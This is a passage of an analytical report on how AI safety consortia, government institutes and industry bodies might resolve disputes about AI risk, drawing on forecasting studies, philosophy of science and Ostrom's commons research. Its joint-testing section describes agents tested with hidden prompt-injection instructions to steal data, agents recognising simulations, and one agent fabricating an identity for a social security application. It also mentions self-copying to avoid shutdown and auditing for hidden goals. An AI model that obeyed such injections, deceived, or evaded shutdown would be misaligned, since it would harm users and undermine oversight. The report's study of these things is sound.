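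One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar AI testing organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, and the sceptics wanted to see AI seek power in practice or help to develop lethal technologies. A consortium with members like these might need to pay for two experiments, because an experiment that informs one group could fail to change the other's views.

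The groups were much closer on the long term. When the question covered the next thousand years and included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the more thought-provoking results. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how bad it would be. Someone who expects a disaster in 400 years may still see no reason to fund research on it this year.

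The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that the disagreement could not come from a lack of information or of contact with other views, because so much exposure to both would have changed people's minds. He is probably right about these participants, but the institute chose them because they disagreed strongly. Consortium members who have thought less about AI risk might change their views more. The estimates are also more than three years old.

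### The institutes' joint tests

The institutes' network has run joint tests since November 2024 to learn how to get comparable results from the same test in different countries and languages. Its members do not register rival predictions about the causes of AI risk.

The first exercise tried out shared methods on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. The UK led the work on cyberattacks, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three members that ran those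 tests.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight languages and gave them to two unnamed models (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The tasks covered both misuse and ordinary failures of deployment. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could mishandle, for example by posting a batch of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

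| What the institutes varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| The model | The larger model passed about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one about 23% |
| The language | Pass rates ran from about 33% to 57% for the larger model and 14% to 35% for the smaller one, with no consistent pattern |
| Temperature, a setting for how random a model's answers are | Korea found no significant difference between 0 and 1 |
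| The size of a model | In Korea's tests, larger versions usually passed more tasks, with one exception on fraud |
| The judge | Two AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15% to 36% and 23% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language |

France also rewrote the instructions for the AI judge, removing a question that required the judge to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew.

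An agent failed a task if it did something harmful, refused a harmless request, or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong for technical reasons. An agent with a pass rate of 23% may therefore have been dangerous in fewer than 77% of tasks. The institutes also ran each model only once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points is only about three tasks.

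Human judges also could not always agree on whether it is safe for an agent to send someone's personal data to a doctor, which determines whether an agent that does so passes. Better software would not remove this disagreement, because it is partly about values.

Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English where agents noticed the simulation, and attributed many of them to unrealistic tools. Test designers can improve the tools, but a researcher worried about misalignment would still ask how many agents noticed without mentioning it.

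The institutes standardised some of their methods as they went along. For the third exercise they used two AI judges instead of one, and they kept the AI verdicts off the main sheet that human judges filled in. Afterwards they recommended agreeing on borderline tasks before testing starts, having people check translations, and examining everything an agent does as well as its final answer. The network issued its first guidance for outside evaluators in 2026.

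The same year, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a narrower test of whether agents leak data when nobody is attacking them. They chose this subject because the third exercise had shown that agents struggle to handle sensitive data even in routine work. The joint tests affected what at least two members studied next without requiring either institute to change its view of what makes AI dangerous.

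### Why a failed prediction may settle nothing

A theory makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instruments work. If a prediction is false, then either the theory or one of these assumptions must be false, but we cannot tell which by logic alone. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951.

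Keeping a theory can be the right choice even when an observation seems to contradict it. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws implied, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, but nobody found that planet, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Before anyone had looked for the two planets, it seemed equally reasonable to propose either one.

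People can keep their views of AI risk despite contrary evidence. A misalignment researcher can explain away good behaviour by saying that the model recognised the tests. A sceptic can blame the Hugging Face break-in on poor containment and still doubt that AI systems develop dangerous goals.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the auxiliary assumptions. One member is 80% sure that a model has hidden goals, and another is 20% sure. They run a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test works, it always finds any hidden goals, and if it fails, it finds nothing. The test finds nothing.

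| Chance that the test works, in both members' view | First member's new estimate | Second member's new estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 11% | 56 points |
| 90% | 29% | 2% | 26 points |

The two members were 60 points apart before the test. If they doubt the test, the result hardly narrows the gap, because the first member mostly attributes the result to a faulty test, and that member's confidence that the test works falls from 50% to 17%. If they both trust the test, the same result closes more than half the gap.

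The trusted test could also bring members closer on how to divide money. In the earlier example of ten units to divide between two possible causes, a member who is 80% sure of one cause would want to give it eight units, and a member who is 20% sure would want to give it two. If the test gave evidence against that cause, the first member would want to give it three units and the second none, which would reduce their disagreement from six units to three.

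A consortium may achieve more by checking whether its tests work than by repeating them. It could plant a hidden goal in a model and ask testers to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of their four teams found the goal. This result gives members a reason to trust the methods those teams used, although a goal that develops by accident might be harder to find than a planted one.

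Even an excellent experiment can only test existing models. Many people who fear misalignment are thinking of later systems, which may be better at recognising tests or hiding what they are doing. They can accept every result on current models without changing their forecast, which may be correct.

Testing a model cannot settle whether competition between developers is the main cause of danger, because competition lies outside the model. A consortium also cannot run an experiment that randomly chooses which companies face rivals. With the companies' records, it could check whether developers shorten their safety tests after a competitor releases a new model, but they might have shortened the tests anyway.

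### What shared tests can still do

People who explain away a result usually have to make a new claim, and that claim may be testable. Kahneman suggested that the students in the second Linda experiment had avoided the error by thinking carefully, which implies that distracting them should bring it back. IIT's supporters blamed a shortage of electrodes, so animal experiments with more electrodes in the right places could rule out that explanation. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists should judge a theory by whether its supporters' changes to it, over time, lead to new predictions that come true or only explain past failures.

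Kahneman did not expect the opponents themselves to give in, saying in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds." According to Nautilus, he still thought such studies were worthwhile because other people might change theirs. That is encouraging for a consortium, where many members and funders are not committed to any one account. But it is also convenient to believe after an inconclusive study, so a consortium should check by asking its uncommitted members for their estimates before and after the experiment.

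Opponents may also come to agree on the data while still disagreeing about how to interpret them. Neither side in the Cogitate study denied that the main analysis did not find the prefrontal burst at the end. Members of an AI consortium who accepted the same record of what a model did could at least stop repeating one another's tests and spend the money on the questions that still divide them, such as whether the model had recognised the test.

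An AI consortium would have to work faster than Cogitate, which took about seven years from the start of its funding to publication in *Nature*. In that time, developers would have replaced the model being tested several times. Members could agree once on the test and on what each result would mean, then run it on every new model. The misalignment researcher who expects trouble only from more capable systems would have to say how capable, and the others could check that prediction when a model reached that level.

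## Who decides when members still disagree?

Members of a consortium can run every experiment they agreed on and still disagree about what makes AI dangerous, but they have to choose next year's projects. Suppose five of six members want to concentrate on misuse, and the sixth thinks misalignment is the greater danger. Who makes the final decision determines how much the sixth member's view affects the choice.

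| How the dispute ends | Example | What happens to the sixth member's view |
|---|---|---|
| The host decides | The NIST consortium | It counts only if the host shares it |
| A board of members decides | The Frontier Model Forum | It gets a hearing but can lose every vote |
| An expert panel decides | The Alignment Project | It depends on who chooses the panel |
| The member leaves | Access Now and the Partnership on AI | The group stops hearing it, but the public may hear it more |
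| Some members found a new body | The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | It can guide the new body, if the member has enough allies and money |

These endings often overlap. A host may announce a decision, for example, and some members may leave because of it.

### The host decides

The US standards agency NIST announced its consortium in November 2023 and launched it in early 2024 with about 200 members. That year it set up five working groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, tests of what models can do, red teaming, and safety and security. People worried about misuse and people worried about careless deployment could both find relevant work in these groups.

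The priorities changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent members a revised cooperative agreement without the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness. NIST had previously encouraged work on discrimination by models and on labelling synthetic content, but it now asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

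The government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, then recommended that the consortium create a measurement science that would promote AI development. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and widened its scope to include innovation and adoption, a change FedScoop traced to that recommendation. NIST said members would now also help promote the use of American AI. A member who thinks competition between developers is the main danger could reasonably see this as adding to the problem.

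NIST assigned the work to six task groups. The last column of the table is an inference from NIST's descriptions of them.

| Task group | Planned work | Causal account it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards, which private standards bodies will finish | Any |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | A tool kit for assessing the risks and effects of AI | Deployment failures |
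| Evaluation and measurement methods | A list of the most important gaps in the science of evaluation | Any |
| Bias effects and notable generative AI limitations | Ways to reduce misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | Misuse and deployment failures |
| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Any |
| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of methods for measuring and testing AI in this area | Misuse |

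NIST runs the fourth group with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. The group still has "bias" in its name, but its work has little to do with discrimination. The third group gives members the most room to influence priorities, because it will take suggestions from many kinds of organisation about what evaluators still can't measure. A misalignment researcher could use the third group to argue for better tests of deception, although none of the six descriptions mentions AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

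Existing members didn't have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. An organisation that refused would presumably lose its place. NIST screens new applicants and admits them in the order they apply, so it isn't trying to balance different views of AI risk.

The amendment also restricts what members can say publicly about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they may use only a fixed paragraph, which states that the member is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science and that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products. Members can also repost NIST's own announcements, but they must send any op-ed or similar article to NIST for clearance.

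NIST has a good reason to control the use of its name, since a company might otherwise advertise its membership as a seal of approval. But the rule as written would also cover a university that wanted to say the consortium was neglecting discrimination. Other groups allow more open dissent. The *International AI Safety Report* describes minority positions, and the joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps gives each camp's reasons separately.

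Members also have to name everyone who takes part, including people who help informally. New staff cannot join the work until NIST signs another amendment, so bringing in an outside specialist to argue a point is slow.

NIST said in July 2026 that it expected activities to resume "in earnest" in August. No public announcement has confirmed that they did. The task groups could have started work without outsiders knowing, because NIST had not published records of the consortium's earlier meetings.

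Letting the host decide has advantages. NIST answers to an elected government, and it can settle in a day what more than 280 members might never agree on. Members can also do other research elsewhere. But the priorities may change again after the next election, so it is risky to plan a study of several years under such a host. A minority view can also become the official one overnight, without any new evidence.

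### A new name for the institutes' network

The network of government institutes changed its name in a similar way. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Two of its members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The British institute replaced it with "security" in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

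The network has no host with NIST's powers. The UK coordinates its work, but each institute answers to its own government and none can make the others sign an amendment. The new name may have helped keep the United States in the group, because governments can agree to measure AI systems without agreeing that the systems are unsafe. This would be the kind of agreement Sunstein describes, in which people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it.

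The institutes have continued their safety work under the new name and have since published their joint tests of fraud and data leaks. A researcher worried about misalignment has therefore lost less here than one worried about discrimination did at NIST. But the network protects a minority view only while some government will pay for work on it. If one institute lost interest in deception tests, the others could carry on without it, but they couldn't make it contribute.

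### Rules and trust in scientific collaborations

Physicists have much more experience than AI researchers in settling arguments between independent organisations. In *Structures of Scientific Collaboration* (2007), Wesley Shrum, Joel Genuth and Ivan Chompalov compared 53 collaborations in physics and neighbouring fields, such as space science and geophysics. They used the American Institute of Physics' collection of interviews with participants.

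They found four types of organisation:

- Bureaucratic collaborations had a hierarchy, written rules and a clear division of labour.
- Leaderless collaborations also had formal rules and divided their work, but no single scientist was in charge.
- Non-specialised collaborations had leaders, but fewer rules and less division of labour.
- Participatory collaborations had little formal structure, and members made most decisions together. Particle physics experiments typically worked this way.

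The NIST consortium is closest to the bureaucratic type, and the institutes' network to the leaderless one.

Shrum and his co-authors expected trust to matter more than it did. Participants who trusted one another less reported more conflict, but projects with more trust did not perform better. Scientists complained about bureaucracy, yet formal rules often protected their independence. On a space mission, for example, managers have to settle how much each team's instrument can weigh and how much power it can draw. Each team can then collect and interpret its own data without asking the others' permission.

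An AI consortium could copy this division. It needs firm rules about who gets time on a shared test facility, because two teams may want the same week, but its members don't have to agree on what the results mean. A member that fears misalignment can lose a vote about the timetable and still publish its own interpretation of the transcripts.

The comparison with physics projects is weaker for arguments about causes. Partners in a physics project usually agree on what to measure before they join, so they argue mostly about designs, schedules and credit. Low trust may do more damage in a group whose members suspect one another of studying the wrong danger.

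### A board of members decides

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) gives the final say to the companies whose fees pay for it. Their representatives sit on the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The FMF is registered under the part of the US tax code that covers trade associations, though it says it does not lobby.

Only a few companies can join. The criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as they stood in 2024, require evidence that a firm can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For this purpose, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Applicants also have to:

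- acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks both to public safety and to society, and publish guidelines for managing those risks
- show that their safety reviews could delay or stop a release
- support safety research, including outside evaluations and independent studies of the effects on society
- take part in the FMF's activities and help to fund them for at least three years.

These rules don't exclude any of the four causal accounts. A company that thinks competition is the main danger could join, and Anthropic, whose chief executive wants developers to slow down, is a founding member. But the first rule excludes nearly all the universities, charities and civil society groups that study discrimination or careless deployment, so their views can reach the board only if a company raises them. Companies may also be reluctant to spend their fees on research into whether competition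 between them is the problem.

When the founders announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, they said they would set up an advisory board within months to help guide its strategy and priorities, and that the board would draw on a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The FMF's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board, so the founders appear to have dropped the plan or replaced it with something less formal. The AI Safety Fund had an advisory committee with independent experts, but that committee advised on grants, not on the FMF's priorities.

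A minority on a member board can lose every vote even if everyone behaves fairly. Suppose six members vote on ten projects one at a time, and the same five prefer misuse work every time. The sixth, which prefers misalignment work, pays a sixth of the budget and gets none of the projects it wanted. If each member could direct half of its own fee, the sixth could spend a twelfth of the budget on misalignment, and the board would still decide together how to spend the other half of the budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund protects minority views similarly by letting each recommender direct a separate sum.

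Members can also trade votes. The sixth member might vote for an expensive biology study if the others vote for a small deception study. This works only if the other five need its vote, and they already have a majority without it.

### Experts choose a detector

In the 1990s CMS, a particle physics collaboration building one of the main experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, had to choose between two technologies for its tracker, which records the paths of charged particles after a collision. The 1998 design used silicon sensors near the collision point and gas-filled detectors called microstrip gas chambers farther out, because silicon seemed too expensive for such a large area.

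In an intense particle beam, sparks could destroy the fine metal strips that carried the gas detectors' signals. The teams working on the detectors found ways to reduce the sparks, and in 1999 their detectors survived several weeks in a demanding beam at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland.

In December 1999, CMS dropped them anyway and decided to make the whole tracker from silicon. Manufacturers had begun to make sensors from larger silicon wafers, which lowered the cost, and machines could now assemble much of the equipment. A single technology would also be simpler to build and run than two. The finished tracker contained about 200 square metres of silicon.

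The physicists who preferred gas had met the standard set for them and still lost, because their rivals had improved in the meantime. A consortium could avoid some bitterness by saying beforehand whether a successful test guarantees funding or only keeps a method in the competition.

The decision involved both a member board and an expert panel. Each institute in CMS has a representative on a collaboration board, which approves the major choices. The new design then went to the LHC Experiments Committee, whose physicists review the experiments for CERN. The members therefore had to justify their choice to people who wouldn't be building the detector. An AI consortium could ask a similar panel to review its members' choices, especially whether they had good reasons for rejecting a minority's proposal.

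Several institutes on the losing side, which had developed gas detectors for CMS, went on to build parts of its silicon tracker. In 2019 and 2020, CMS installed gas detectors of a related kind elsewhere in the experiment. ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the collider, had kept gas-filled tubes in the outer part of its tracker. Both experiments reported the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN supported two collaborations with different designs, so a wrong choice by either would have done less harm.

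Supporters of gas and silicon agreed on what a good tracker should do, so the experts could compare precision, durability and cost. A panel would find it much harder to compare a study of jailbreaks with a study of hidden goals, because each could succeed without helping with the other's problem. Experts can judge whether the two studies are feasible, but their answer on which danger comes first will depend largely on what they believed before they joined the panel.

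An expert panel's decision can also last a long time. In 2014, a panel advising the US government on particle physics recommended that the government reassess its research programme on muon accelerators, which would use a heavy relative of the electron. The programme wound down. In 2023, the next panel called for new research that could lead to a muon collider. Supporters got another chance partly because the government convenes a new panel every decade or so. Developers replace their AI models so quickly that a consortium would probably need to reopen its decisions every year or two and change some of the experts each time.

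### Leaving

The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It had hoped the Partnership would help civil society groups change how companies behave. In its public resignation letter, it said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically, and that there was less and less for groups like itself to do there. Access Now was also campaigning to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and a partnership that included companies selling facial recognition was unlikely to join that campaign.

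The resignation drew attention to a complaint that most people outside the Partnership would otherwise not have heard, but it did not force the Partnership to do anything. The Partnership lost Access Now's advice and good name but kept the companies and their money. A company that left the FMF would take its fees, its reports of new jailbreaks and possibly its models. The threat of leaving is therefore much more useful to a company than to a small charity, even if the charity has the better argument.

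The economist Albert Hirschman explained in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how departures can make an organisation worse. His main example was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even as it lost customers to lorries. The customers who cared most about quality switched first, and they were also the ones who would have complained loudest. The railway's managers could rely on public money and felt little pressure from the customers who remained.

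The same could happen to a consortium. Once the sixth member has gone, the remaining five agree more, and they may mistake that for progress. Hirschman also thought the possibility of leaving could make complaints more effective, as long as people did not leave too soon. The FMF's three-year funding commitment may help, since a company that has promised to keep paying has a reason to stay and argue.

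When a member leaves, a consortium could ask which decision it objected to and what would bring it back. Publishing the answer would help outsiders tell whether the dispute was about AI risk or fees. NIST's limits on public statements would make this difficult for members of its consortium, at least while they still belonged to it.

### Founding a new body

People who leave sometimes start a rival organisation, as several former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic in 2021. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a new body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), without leaving the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

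The idea came from an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published on 14 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing it before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September.

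The companies first wanted a partnership with the federal government, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan reports that the order did not have enough support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials.

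The White House then told the three companies to reach an agreement within the industry before it got involved, Infobae reports. They did not reach one. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

Founding a new body lets the three companies go ahead without persuading Meta. This would be harder in the FMF, where Meta is a member and has a representative on the board. There is no public evidence that they chose a separate organisation for this reason.

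SAFA would set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors, and define how companies should carry out their voluntary safety promises. The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, the US government's centre, already does some of this testing. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to add its own evaluations. The group has not settled how the two bodies would divide the work or avoid duplicating it.

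Whoever runs the tests will strongly influence which causal account gets attention. A body with money for only a few evaluations might test every new model for help with biological weapons and never check whether it sabotages its supervisors. If SAFA certified outside testers instead of running the tests itself, different testers could look for different dangers. But companies could then choose the testers least likely to find a problem, unless SAFA or a government assigned testers to them.

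The other dispute is about whom SAFA should cover. 李 reports that the working group does not expect to include Meta or many developers of open-source models in the first round of assessments. The standards could apply to their models later if those models became capable enough. SAFA would set the threshold itself, and it has not decided who can become a member. A low threshold would bind small companies that had no part in writing the rules, but a high one could miss a dangerous model from a developer outside the group.

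Smaller companies have reason to worry about this. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who also objected to an antitrust waiver, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he has a commercial interest in who writes them because Cohere competes with the founders. His objection still makes sense, because a testing rule that costs Google very little could ruin a company with a hundredth of its income.

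Other critics doubt that companies can regulate themselves. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Infobae cites doubts in one analysis about whether SAFA can be independent if the same three companies write the rules and undergo the assessments. A person who had worked with the FMF told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by creating a new institution that may not solve the problem. The FMF was founded in 2023 with research and standards among its aims, and three of its four founders now want another new institution.

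Supporters can reply that the only current alternative to SAFA is no common rules. Congress has not passed a law, and the White House asked the industry to go first. Hassabis argues that a testing body needs a lot of money, probably mostly from industry, to hire excellent technical staff and pay for computing power. Some company representatives still hope the government will join later. Supporters can therefore argue for starting tests in 2027 with an imperfect body, since a better-designed one might never open.

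The comparison with FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, supports the critics more than the founders. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine or expel firms. SAFA would start without any of this. In late September it had no legal charter and no way to enforce its standards, so a company that disliked a result could ignore it or leave. If SAFA tried to delay a rival's release, it might also face problems under competition law.

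SAFA could still help people who hold a minority view. The companies have considered Beth Barnes, who runs the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI, as scientific advisers. Both have worked for years on the risk that people lose control of AI systems, so SAFA would probably consider that risk if they were chosen. The shortlists are uncertain, though, because the working group had not contacted everyone on them. Christiano also recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, which would give him a tie to a company SAFA would assess. None of the reported candidates is known mainly for work on discrimination or other ordinary failures of deployment.

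By early December 2026, no company had announced the launch of SAFA, which The Information reported in September was targeted for the end of the year or early 2027. Before SAFA exists, the companies will have to make some of the decisions meant for it. Under the White House's AI accord, all three have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, according to CNA. Each company will have to decide what makes an auditor qualified, and SAFA may later find it hard to reject auditors its founders have already hired.

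## What makes shared governance last?

A consortium that has settled one dispute still has to keep its members cooperating through the next. The best evidence on how groups do this comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems run as commons, meaning that a group uses the resource jointly and governs it by its own rules. Some groups have done this for centuries.

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless someone outside the group stops them. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had avoided this outcome. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight design principles, features she found in the long-lasting cases and not in the failures.

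In her chapter in Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom recalled that she spent weeks looking for specific rules that the successful groups shared, and felt like "a dope" when she couldn't find any. She then looked for more general features they had in common.

### The eight principles

Most of these examples come from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010). The two lobster examples come from *Evolution of the Maine Lobster Co-management Law* (Acheson, Stockwell and Wilson, 2000), and the last comes from Ostrom's chapter.

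1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users. In Maine, lobster fishers from each harbour claim and defend their own area.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly. In one Andean irrigation system, farmers who water more land do more of the maintenance.
3. A say in the rules for most of the people who have to follow them. In Japan's Nishikanbara district, groups of water users help to change the daily rules.
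4. Monitoring by people who answer to the users. Households near Jylachitti Forest in Nepal paid two guards and supervised them.
5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. Three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, had such penalties on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.
6. Quick and cheap ways to settle conflicts. Irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements that courts helped them reach more than a century ago.
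7. Outside recognition of the group's right to organise. Maine's legislature let lobster fishers elect councils that propose some of their own rules.
8. Nested layers of organisation for large resources. An irrigation system may have one set of rules for dividing water among its main canals and another for farmers along a single channel.

The fifth principle puzzled Ostrom because the first fine was often too small to make cheating unprofitable. She came to see the fine mainly as a way to show offenders that somebody had noticed and to reassure everyone else that they weren't the only ones following the rules. Many people will follow a burdensome rule as long as they believe most others do too.

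### How well have the principles held up?

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and scored each from 1 (highly unsupportive of Ostrom's principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so the criticism came more from argument than from fieldwork. The 31 studies that never mentioned the principles were at least as supportive as those that set out to test them, which suggests that Ostrom's admirers did not produce the result.

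They also coded 77 cases as successes or failures where they could, and split three of the principles in two. The totals in the table differ because many case studies left out some of the information.

| Feature | Successes among cases that had it | Successes among cases that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
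| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

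The successes and failures differ most in whether they had accountable monitors and fair costs. The evidence for nested layers is the weakest, and the difference there could be due to chance.

These are correlations, and sometimes the cause runs the other way. In a study of 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in trouble. Randomised trials in six countries give better evidence on monitoring. Researchers introduced it in 400 communities, compared them with 347 others, and found that it modestly reduced people's use of the shared resource.

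In *Explaining success and failure in the commons* (2016), Baggio, Barnett and colleagues recoded 69 of the cases using the same eleven features. Successful groups had 8.7 of the features on average, and failed groups had 4.3. No single feature was enough for success. The mix of features that mattered also depended on the resource. Clear rules about who may fish mattered more when the fish move around, and monitoring mattered more in forests and irrigation systems.

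This is weaker support than it looks. Only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. Baggio and colleagues also counted a case as successful only if it had no conflict or trust problems, which are probably less common in groups with fair rules and good ways to settle disputes. Part of the link may therefore come from their definition of success.

Some critics think the principles are too rigid. Herders in dry parts of Africa often need to use a neighbour's pasture when the rain fails, so fixed boundaries could hurt them. Others point out that a village can have an assembly on paper while a few powerful families make the decisions. Cox and colleagues agree with critics who say the list is incomplete. For example, when a new road or market gives people other ways to earn a living, they depend less on the resource, and cooperation can weaken. Cox and colleagues also warn that they did not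 test the principles on anything larger than a community.

### What carries over to research?

Using a research finding does not use it up, as catching a fish does. If ten teams read a paper on jailbreaks, an eleventh team loses nothing. Private tests are an exception, because sharing the questions can spoil the tests.

The resources that produce findings are limited. If one team has a computing cluster for the week, another has to wait. Staff who spend a month testing for biological dangers can't spend it testing for deception, and a single leak can destroy trust that took years to build. But a research group suffers more often from people contributing too little than from people taking too much, which is the common problem in a fishery.

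Access to models is an unusual case because the resource has an owner. Ostrom and her colleague Edella Schlager divided property into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others, and to sell. They found that groups could look after a resource for a long time without the right to sell it, but that the right to exclude others helped a lot. An outside researcher with access to a company's model usually has only the rights to enter and harvest. The company keeps the others and can withdraw access.

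The legal scholars Brett Frischmann, Michael Madison and Katherine Strandburg adapted Ostrom's methods for shared knowledge in *Governing Knowledge Commons* (2014). Their framework is a set of questions for case studies and prescribes no features. The questions cover what the group shares and how it creates it, who belongs and what they want, which rules people actually follow, and who gains or loses as a result. The question about creation is the main addition, because research results, unlike fish, don't already exist when people make rules about them.

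One of the book's case studies, by Strandburg, Frischmann and Can Cui, is about a medical consortium that studies urea cycle disorders. People with these rare genetic conditions can't clear ammonia from their blood properly, and a single hospital sees too few of them for a good study. The consortium's hospitals therefore follow patients under a common protocol and pool the data. They still have to divide what is scarce, including grant money, publication credit and access to patients, who can take part in only so many studies.

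The consortium belongs to a larger network funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The network provides a shared data centre and requires each consortium to involve patient groups, so this is also a case of nested layers. But cooperation is easier for these members than for people who disagree about AI risk, because they already knew that faulty genes cause the disorders they study. They could argue about treatments and credit without disputing the cause.

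### When members differ

In 2001, George Varughese and Ostrom tested whether diverse groups cooperate badly, as economists and political scientists have long suspected. They compared 18 communities that used forests in the hills of Nepal. Differences in wealth, in caste or ethnicity, and in how far people lived from the forest were not good predictors of how much a community did together to look after its forest.

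Some communities wrote rules that made their differences easier to live with, for example by offering people who lived far away a different kind of membership. Varughese and Ostrom thought this happened when the people who controlled the rules would benefit from improving them. Eighteen communities are too few to rule out a moderate effect of such differences, but the study shows that some very mixed groups managed well.

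In 2004 Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed forest research from several countries and came to a similar view. Differences do most harm when they reduce trust or give members opposed interests. For example, a family with many cattle might want to turn part of a forest into pasture, while its neighbours need the firewood. Good rules can compensate for such a difference or even reduce it. Drawing on laboratory research, *Playing nice in the sandbox* (2020) also recommends flexible rules that suit the kind of difference in the group.

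Conversation helps too. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* describes experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a shared resource, but took less once they could talk, even though nothing they said was binding.

None of this directly shows what makes shared governance last in an AI consortium. The Nepal study measured wealth, caste and distance, but not beliefs about what was damaging the forest. Maine's lobster fishery is a better comparison.

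### The lobsters of Maine

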